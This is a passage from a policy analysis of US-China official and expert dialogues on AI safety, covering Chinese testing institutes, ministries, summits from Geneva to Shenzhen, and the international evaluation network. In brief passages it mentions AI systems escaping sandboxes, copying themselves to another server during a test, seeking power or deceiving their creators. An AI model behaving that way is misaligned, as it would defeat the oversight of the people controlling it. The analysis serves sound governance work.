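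CAICT's main strength is its reach across Chinese industry. Its AI Industry Alliance has 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). In 2025 the alliance published 58 technical specifications and developed several testing frameworks. Much of this work has little to do with frontier risks, and the working groups added that year cover farming, smart ports and companies that supply AI applications. CAICT could help turn an agreed test method into an industry standard, but a team studying a new kind of sandbox escape would do better to start in Shanghai.

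BAAI is technically strong and well connected, but the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2025, which makes any technical exchange with it legally uncertain.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, does not compete with the laboratories. It issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, together with the national computer emergency response centre and under the guidance of the internet regulator. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and adds a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, and a natural reference document for technical talks. It could also be a starting point for a shared vocabulary. But TC260 grades categories of risk, so a laboratory would still have to measure where a given model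 falls.

### Safety effort or diplomatic front?

There are good reasons to take CnAISDA seriously. Yao and Zhang called for a Chinese institute before CnAISDA existed, and both have signed joint statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI. In its founding document, CnAISDA proposed early warning thresholds for systems "that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has government backing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

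Concern about extreme risks is also easy to find outside the network. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements on the subject, including a warning that AI could cause human extinction in the long term. President Xi Jinping made AI safety a main theme of his 2026 WAIC speech. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

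Most of this evidence consists of statements, though, and sceptics point to what CnAISDA lacked. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, which is odd for a body meant to influence Chinese developers. It described its role as representing China in dealings with foreign institutes. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests that Beijing had not decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. CnAISDA also works mainly abroad, whereas the supervision system that the Third Plenum had called for was supposed to work inside China.

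Conditions inside China also support the sceptics. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to developers and people close to the regulators at WAIC in 2026, reports that regulators still see safety mainly as controlling information, and that frontier laboratories generally treat it as compliance. The laboratories largely left loss of control out of their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

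The evidence is consistent with CnAISDA being a diplomatic platform whose members include real laboratories. The Shanghai laboratory's tests are the best sign of serious Chinese work, but they are weaker evidence about the network, because the laboratory could have run them without it. The 2026 meeting suggests that the network's agenda is becoming more technical. Funding, staff or a formal role in testing Chinese models would be much stronger evidence of commitment, because the government would have to give something up to provide any of them. Even if the sceptics are right, an American institute could still use CnAISDA as a point of contact, provided it asks which member will do the work.

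### Which ministries and party bodies decide

None of the testing institutes regulates AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to deciding what those companies may release. Companies must register generative AI services with it, and developers of large language models must complete security assessments. CAISI has no comparable power. But the CAC began as an internet regulator, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. A model can pass a review focused on forbidden political content even if it is very good at breaking into computers.

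Other ministries hold the remaining powers. The NDRC plans investment and computing infrastructure, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security in companies, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and threats to the state. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for quickly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The armed forces follow AI through their own science and technology commission.

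Party leaders supervise these bodies through overlapping commissions. Cai Qi, effectively Xi's chief of staff, sits on both the commission above the CAC and the national security commission. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, oversees economic planning and science. Asia Society argues that Xi deliberately divided the AI portfolio among senior leaders. This prevents any one of them from controlling it, but it also means that foreign negotiators have no counterpart below Xi who can commit the whole system.

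The foreign ministry can commit very little of the Chinese government. It led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, but it relies on outside experts, notably Xue's institute at Tsinghua, for its knowledge of AI. According to Asia Society, it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security or the military. Its diplomats could promise in good faith that Chinese developers will test new models for dangerous cyber skills. But they could only ask the CAC to add such a test to its assessments, MIIT to support a standard for it, and the security ministries to accept whatever the developers disclosed, and the promise would depend on all of them agreeing.

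In September 2026 China put its trade negotiators in charge instead. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegation that met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September, and the two sides also discussed AI, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication under* (2026).

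He is a much stronger counterpart than a foreign ministry department. He belongs to the Politburo, oversees finance and domestic commerce, and has allies in the NDRC. But the CAC, the security services and the armed forces are outside his portfolio, and Cai and Ding outrank him. The foreign ministry also still speaks publicly about the dialogue. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to use the channel with Washington, but that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

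American officials have met different Chinese ministries at different events. A vice minister of science led China's delegation to Bletchley Park, the foreign ministry went to Geneva, and the trade team went to New York. A technical body that attended each time could give the talks some continuity, but China has not named one.

### The gap between expertise and authority

Suppose the Shanghai laboratory learned from American testers how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, and then found that a Chinese company's unreleased model was dangerously good at them. The laboratory would have needed the company's permission to run the test. It could warn the company and send its results to the CAC. If the CAC had no rule about such skills, its officials would have to decide whether the finding justified a delay, perhaps after consulting the security ministries. MIIT and the NDRC might object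 that a delay would hurt a leading Chinese company. The dispute could then go up to Cai, Ding or Xi, who would need the laboratory's help to judge the test.

This is China's version of the gap between expertise and authority. In the United States, CAISI would face a similar problem with the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Department.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
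| Security review | NSA, CISA and Treasury, through a voluntary review of cyber abilities | CAC, through compulsory assessments; the public security and state security ministries; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, through the trade talks; State Department | He Lifeng and the commerce ministry, through the trade talks; foreign ministry |
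| Political decision | The president and his White House staff | Xi, the Politburo Standing Committee and the party commissions |

China's regulator has compulsory powers, but the country's best testers work at other institutions. Asia Society adds that Chinese testers do not appear to have links with cyber and biosecurity agencies, as CAISI does, or a way to test models under classified conditions.

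Pairing institutions by function could therefore lead to lopsided meetings. CAISI's closest technical match is a laboratory that sells AI. The CAC has power over releases, while the American agencies closest to it in that role can only ask companies to cooperate.

### Is the gap a bigger obstacle than mistrust?

Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry are fundamental, but suggests that weak institutions "may be the more immediate constraint". It argues that leaders can agree to talk even when they distrust each other, but their agreement achieves little unless somebody can set thresholds, test models against them and make companies act on the results. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has a named technical body, which is consistent with this argument.

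But two governments that distrust each other might also deliberately avoid naming a counterpart. Supporting the claim requires cases in which only one of these obstacles, distrust or the lack of a counterpart, was present.

The United States and its allies have done technical work together even though some of their institutes lacked authority or had a loose structure. The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, when the American one had no more power over companies than CAISI has now. Canada and France belong to the international network of safety institutes, although both have chosen decentralised structures, as China has. But these countries trust each other, and Britain had a well-funded institute with its own testers, which CnAISDA lacks.

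There is also evidence that the expertise can exist without the trust. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could exchange written test methods without settling who regulates AI in either country. Yet Asia Society itself observes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers, even at international conferences both attended. It adds that when Chinese researchers argue they cannot assess a system properly without access to it, people in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology.

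Graylin's conversations in Shanghai suggest the same. The Chinese participants he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements, and he calls this lack of trust "the binding constraint". But he argues that the United States has no structure to carry out a technical arrangement and no political coalition to sustain one, and should fix this first. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that adversaries can make a narrow deal without trusting each other. The precedent also supports Asia Society's argument, since the navies bound by its rules also commanded the ships.

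Mistrust is probably the main obstacle to modest exchanges, and the gap matters more as the two sides try to promise more. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could compare their methods for counting a model's attempts at a task if their superiors allowed it. An agreement to delay any model that passed a certain score would be much harder. The CAC would have to act on a test it does not run, American companies would have to accept a binding limit on their releases, and each government would need a way to tell whether the other had kept its word.

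## What official contact has there been?

American and Chinese officials have held two known working meetings on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at five summits since November 2023. Published accounts of these meetings mention diplomats, trade negotiators, security staff and regulators, but no institute that tests models.

### Geneva, May 2024

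President Biden and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at the Filoli estate, south of San Francisco, in November 2023. China Daily (2023) listed this commitment alongside others on narcotics, the climate and high-level military contacts. The first talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry put its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs in charge of the Chinese delegation, although other agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI governance. The science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT supported the department. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies.

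China therefore sent the diplomats who manage relations with the United States, backed by agencies with power over Chinese companies, while the United States sent people who knew AI policy. Geopolitechs lists no testing body on either side. The US AI Safety Institute was only about six months old, and CnAISDA did not yet exist.

According to Geopolitechs, China saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as the two countries had used climate talks, while the United States wanted to manage particular risks. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, including export controls on chips. It also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. The Americans did not endorse that, and preferred to speak of building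 "global consensus" rather than of rules or standards.

Specialists could have done little about most of this. Testers who measure how well a model finds software flaws cannot settle whether China should be allowed to buy advanced chips.

Each government published its own account of the day. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". They issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs considers this unsurprising for a first meeting at a tense time, and regards a calm discussion of AI safety between the two sides as progress in itself.

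Geopolitechs also records an agreement to hold a second round, but none followed, partly because the American presidency changed. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration was lukewarm about a safety dialogue, and its dealings with China on AI centred on chips and computing power. However, Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to meet again. That is not very long, since the first round took six months to arrange, but the lack of a second meeting suggests that neither side was in a hurry. Asia Society's explanation, that generalists staffed the talks, fits China's choice of lead department better than it fits the American delegation.

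### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi last met in person at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced afterwards that both sides wanted to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not be able to order a nuclear strike by itself.

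This is the most specific commitment about AI that the two governments made before 2026, but it does not cover conventional weapons, AI that advises a commander, or the commercial models that CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory test. The leaders could make the promise without help from testers because it concerned who gives an order, which each government already controls for its own forces. Checking whether the other side kept the promise would be a much harder technical problem, and the sentence the White House published provides no means of doing so.

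### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since his own in 2017. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A few days later, on 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

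The White House had not formally announced a dialogue at that point. Trump and Bessent had confirmed parts of the story in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribes, but their accounts of the plan differed. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that something "could be" set up, but added that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a country one is competing with. Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He mentioned Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how quickly models were improving.

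Bessent's aim would have affected the two countries' companies differently. The leading American developers mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers, so they can cut off a criminal group. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so they have no way to cut off a group that uses their models. China would probably have had to do more than the United States under a strict protocol against non-state actors. Guo did not mention this aim, and spoke instead of promoting AI's development, improving its governance and contributing to "the progress of human civilization".

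After the Beijing meeting, the two governments had an agreement to talk, but no published text, agenda or lead agency. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in science and technology ties, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

### Trade officials take over

The choice of lead agency became public in July, when Reuters cited five unnamed sources as saying that Bessent would head the American delegation at talks planned for September, according to Quartz (2026). The participants and agenda were still undecided. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says the two governments wanted to meet before Xi's visit to Washington, due to begin around 24 September.

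Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade negotiations, added AI to them. Their teams met in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of the economic and trade consultations. Besides AI, the subjects included tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur, according to the commerce ministry's list in Global Times.

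The commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, although the two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva. The ministry thus treated the meeting as the start of a new series, run by different people.

Most of what is known about the substance of the consultation comes from American sources. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The proposal is narrower than what the governments announced a few days later, because it would exclude an accident that did serious commercial damage without threatening anyone's security. The Chinese side described the whole consultation as candid, in-depth and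 constructive, according to China Daily, but did not comment publicly on the American proposal.

Putting AI under the trade talks helped because Bessent and He already met regularly and had access to their presidents, whereas the two sides had to set up the Geneva meeting from scratch. But a trade delegation has little reason to include someone who knows how to contain a model during a test, and no published account of the New York talks mentions such a person.

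### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. AI had become the most widely anticipated subject of the summit after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic that month and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter regulation of frontier models and said it would require US-Chinese cooperation. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump had called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media suspected a ploy to help the United States.

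The presidents were friendlier about AI in person. Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The Chinese service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported both remarks in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026).

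The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Foreign Ministry followed on 26 September with a one-page statement that ABC News found light on detail. The State Council's English website also carried China's wording on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI lines from both governments, allowing a close comparison.

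| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
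| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |
| Body in charge | None named | None named |

The two governments agree on almost everything of substance. Both confirm that their dialogue covers benefits as well as risks and that a separate channel for incidents will follow, though neither defines an incident. Both call the meeting planned for November the "next" exchange, which implies that they count the New York talks as the first.

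The main disagreement is over terminology. The White House presented the term "super intelligence" as a joint decision, but Chinese officials were still saying "AI" the next day and have continued to do so. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover any of the accidents that have happened so far. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same events. They would still be wise to put this in writing before an incident, such as a chatbot breaking into a bank's systems, forces officials to decide quickly whether the channel covers it.

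The timetable also differs slightly. The Chinese wording sets the month as November, while "by November" could allow an earlier date, and Sputnik's Chinese service translated it as "before November". Bessent later spoke of talks in November, so the Americans seem to have understood the date as the Chinese did.

According to the Chinese statement, the two sides also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This is separate from the AI channel, but an accident involving a military AI system could plausibly fall under either arrangement, and the governments have not publicly explained how the two relate.

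### What each side wanted the dialogue to become

In the following weeks, officials described the new dialogue quite differently. Kratsios, whose White House office promotes American AI, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but maintained that the United Nations should be the main forum.

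Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further on 23 October, at a meeting with American visitors who included John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees. He called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (People's Daily, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). This is close to what Kratsios had ruled out. The same disagreement had come up in Geneva two years earlier, under a different American president, so personalities are unlikely to explain it.

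Two laboratories could still compare test methods. The difficulty would come later, if China wanted to present a shared method as the start of a global standard and the United States wanted to keep it as a private understanding.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans in a speech on 10 November. He said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes reports his view that either side should be able to quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Before the Shenzhen summit, he also spoke of exchanging testing practices.

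In May, Bessent's aim was to keep models away from non-state actors. He moved to an alert system in September, and by November he was also talking about evaluation. Evaluation is the only item in the official record that clearly describes the work of CAISI or the Shanghai laboratory. But it was still only Bessent's expectation, and he did not publicly say who would carry out the exchange.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

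Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them as openly warm towards each other but still in dispute over AI chips and export controls. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the meeting.

Accounts of what they agreed about AI vary:

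- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.
- Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).
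- Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reports.

These could be three descriptions of one understanding or three separate points. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government is known to have published a text containing "minimum guardrails". Until one does, the phrase is best treated as a press report. Trump's version broadly supports it, but he did not explain which rules he meant, who would write them or whether companies would have to follow them.

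Bessent's version is the most specific. It covers all military decisions that use AI, whereas the Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in other ways. It comes from a television interview, while Biden's White House issued the Lima sentence as a statement. Its word "involved" is also looser than Lima's "control". An officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes because a computer suggested them is involved in the decision, but may not be controlling it.

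EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. This does not contradict what Trump said at the White House the next day, since he could reject rules made by many countries and still want an arrangement with Xi. In that case, a technical channel that directly linked two institutions would be more acceptable to Washington than one run through an international body.

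### The missing November exchange

Public reports do not establish whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes said it was still due and that nobody had publicly said who would staff the incident channel. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was set for November. Neither gave an exact date or a list of participants.

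Officials may have treated the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. The word is loose enough, and both governments used it in their English texts. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had promised a "next round", which sounds more like a meeting of delegations, and Caixin evidently did not think that Shenzhen had replaced it. The delegations could also have met quietly in the last week of November, but Chinese state media reported the New York talks within a day, and the commerce ministry discussed them publicly four days after they took place. A November round would probably have received similar attention. As of 6 December 2026, the attendance, agenda and results of any such meeting are unknown.

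The next known opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December. ABC News reports that the two presidents agreed at the Washington summit to meet there. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) gives a slightly more cautious Chinese version, in which each side agreed to support the other's summit and the two presidents "intend" to attend. Neither report mentions an AI session between the two countries. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress in Miami is more likely to come from a private meeting than from the summit's agenda.

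Trade could easily crowd out the AI dialogue, because Bessent and He would have to find time for both. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January, and the two men are responsible for it.

### Where the specialists were

The official record shows more technical expertise in the earlier talks than in the later ones. In Geneva, the Americans sent officials who worked on AI safety, and China sent officials from four agencies with responsibilities for technology. In New York, the trade teams handled AI along with tariffs. Governments rarely publish full delegation lists, so a CAISI tester or a Tsinghua professor may have attended or written a briefing paper, but neither government mentioned it.

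One reason is that the commitments so far have not needed them. Presidents can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and treasury officials can agree to exchange views. Asia Society would expect the talks to stall at this point and leave "a channel rather than a process", though ten weeks is a short time to judge a new dialogue.

The subjects now being discussed are more demanding. In the November article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's exchange on testing would address some of the same questions. Trade officials could start such a discussion, but to finish it they would have to bring in people from CAISI and a Chinese laboratory, or ask the companies.

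## What do expert dialogues and third countries already carry?

American and Chinese specialists already exchange definitions, research priorities and published test methods at private meetings or through institutions in other countries. These exchanges supply some of the shared vocabulary and methods that a technical channel would need. Public accounts of the exchanges do not mention unpublished test results or access to unreleased models.

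### The Tsinghua and Brookings dialogue

The best-documented private talks grew out of a July 2019 conference, where researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to their hosts at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first round took place that October. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), members of both teams describe how the talks work.

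For the first few years the teams published nothing about their meetings, which took some pressure off the participants. Each side circulated memos before the early rounds. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand the technology's faults and will rush it into service anyway, they have a reason to cut corners too. A competent Chinese memo on those faults weakens that reason. But the people who wrote it don't command the Chinese armed forces, so it can't show what those forces will do.

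The teams also played games based on scenarios that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote about accidents, such as the unintended use of an AI-enabled weapon. She left out which country was responsible, so the players could discuss how to prevent a war without having to defend their own governments. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

Their most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Participants had found that without shared definitions they could not tell exactly what the other side thought. Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on the glossary, says the group wanted to know why the two sides understood phrases such as "meaningful human control" differently, and did not insist on a single definition. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and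 colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds of talks and three reports on terminology.

The latest rounds came closer to the concerns of the AI safety institutes. More than 30 people met in Dubai in November 2025 for the 13th round, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control". They also worked through two scenarios, one about non-state actors who threaten national security and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently. At the 14th round, in Munich in February 2026, participants returned to the tiers and terminology and also discussed alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend (CISS, 2026). Neither summary includes the tiers or the definitions.

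Such definitions would matter to testers. If a model copied itself to another server during a test and staff deleted the copy an hour later, one laboratory might record a loss of control, while another might reserve the term for a model that nobody can stop. Their incident counts would differ even if their models behaved identically.

An official link would let CAISI and a Chinese laboratory apply an agreed definition to real models and to their unpublished results. It would also be faster than the dialogue between the Tsinghua and Brookings teams, who have met about once every six months. Members of those teams could presumably call each other after an accident, but none of them could speak for a government.

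### Did their ideas reach the governments?

The best candidate is the rule that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and was an under secretary of defense under President Biden, says the two teams found they agreed on this aim. He adds with pride that Biden and Xi then endorsed it in Lima in November 2024.

Kahl had the connections to bring an idea from the talks to the White House, and the order of events is consistent with that. But he does not describe anyone doing so, and the White House sentence on the subject doesn't mention the dialogue. Both governments also had their own obvious reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. The evidence supports the claim that the experts agreed on the principle, but not the claim that the presidents adopted it because of them.

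Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* makes the broader claim that the talks helped prepare the official Geneva meeting of May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, calls that meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026). He says the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda, so officials made poor use of any groundwork the experts had laid.

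The threat from non-state actors is a more recent case. In early 2026, Kyle Chan built on remarks Kahl made at one of the rounds and proposed three measures: common safety guidelines for releasing models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and AI hotlines for emergencies. His essay is part of a collection by members of both delegations (Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*). Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that Treasury officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as an area of possible cooperation before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel, which resembles the hotlines Chan proposed.

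Here too, Bessent could have reached the same view without reading anything from Brookings. He cited Anthropic's Mythos when he explained his worry about powerful models in the wrong hands.

In October 2025, former officials and experts met in Beijing for the eighth round of a separate, unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) recommended government talks on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods", which the participants considered more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Each country could keep its own tests, as long as specialists in the other could interpret the scores. About a year later, Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices, but no public document connects his remark to the recommendation.

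### The scientists' declarations

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists who want to influence governments publicly. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023 with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* recounts that participants at the 2024 Beijing meeting agreed on red lines no developer should cross, including building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they discussed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification. Under its proposed "safety assurance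 framework", developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines.

Yao and Zhang had already called at home for a Chinese institute in July 2024, before the Venice declaration repeated the demand. The declaration therefore cannot have been the origin of the idea, although China presented CnAISDA five months after it. Yao and Zhang's personal standing in Beijing probably mattered more than the text.

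The London declaration of 2026 concentrates on cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration's main warning is that within a year, non-state actors with very little technical skill will be able to carry out some attacks that once required a state. The signatories ask governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build their evaluation capacity.

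These statements show that leading scientists in both countries worry about many of the same dangers, and officials can borrow the wording. But the statements don't include a threshold that a tester could apply. Someone checking the London forecast would need to know how much help current models give an unskilled attacker, and American officials keep part of that evidence classified. An official channel could not release the classified evidence, but it would let government specialists explain why they agreed or disagreed with the forecast.

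### The Track 1.5 dialogue

The party's International Department and the Asia Society host a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. The third round took place in Beijing in August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), the participants came from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and from American organisations including the Asia Society.

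The American delegates had unusual access. China Daily (2026) reports that Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, received them on 24 August. But the agenda covered trade, healthcare, food security and cultural ties as well as AI, according to the Guangdong news site Newsgd. Published accounts mention a general wish to cooperate on AI but no test methods or technical project.

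This dialogue therefore has the opposite weakness to the scientists' meetings. A visitor could tell a senior Chinese leader that the two countries should compare evaluations, but someone else would have to do the comparing. An official link would give the attending Chinese agencies a specific request to answer.

### The network of safety institutes

CAISI already exchanges methods with foreign government testers through a network that excludes China. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was first proposed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Chinese representatives attended, but China was not among the countries that committed to building the network, according to DigiChina. China's role in the network's joint testing exercises was still uncertain in early 2025.

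In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The British institute became the coordinator. The narrower focus on measurement could make the network more acceptable in Washington, where CAISI had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

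In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. It covers how to choose benchmarks, record their settings, score answers and draw out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two laboratories that recorded their settings this way could find out why their scores for the same model differ.

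The guidance complements a NIST document on evaluation and is available online. A tester in Shanghai can therefore use methods that American specialists helped develop, although China had no official part in writing the guidance. But the tester cannot question the drafters at a members' meeting or learn what went wrong in a joint test. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data on CBRN weapons and details of jailbreaks.

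China could gain more from membership than from a link with CAISI alone, since it would reach ten sets of testers at once. But the other members would have to agree, and DigiChina expected continued opposition to Chinese participation. CnAISDA's launch has not changed the list of members. A direct link would need only two governments to agree, although one of them is the most likely to object.

### Britain and Singapore in between

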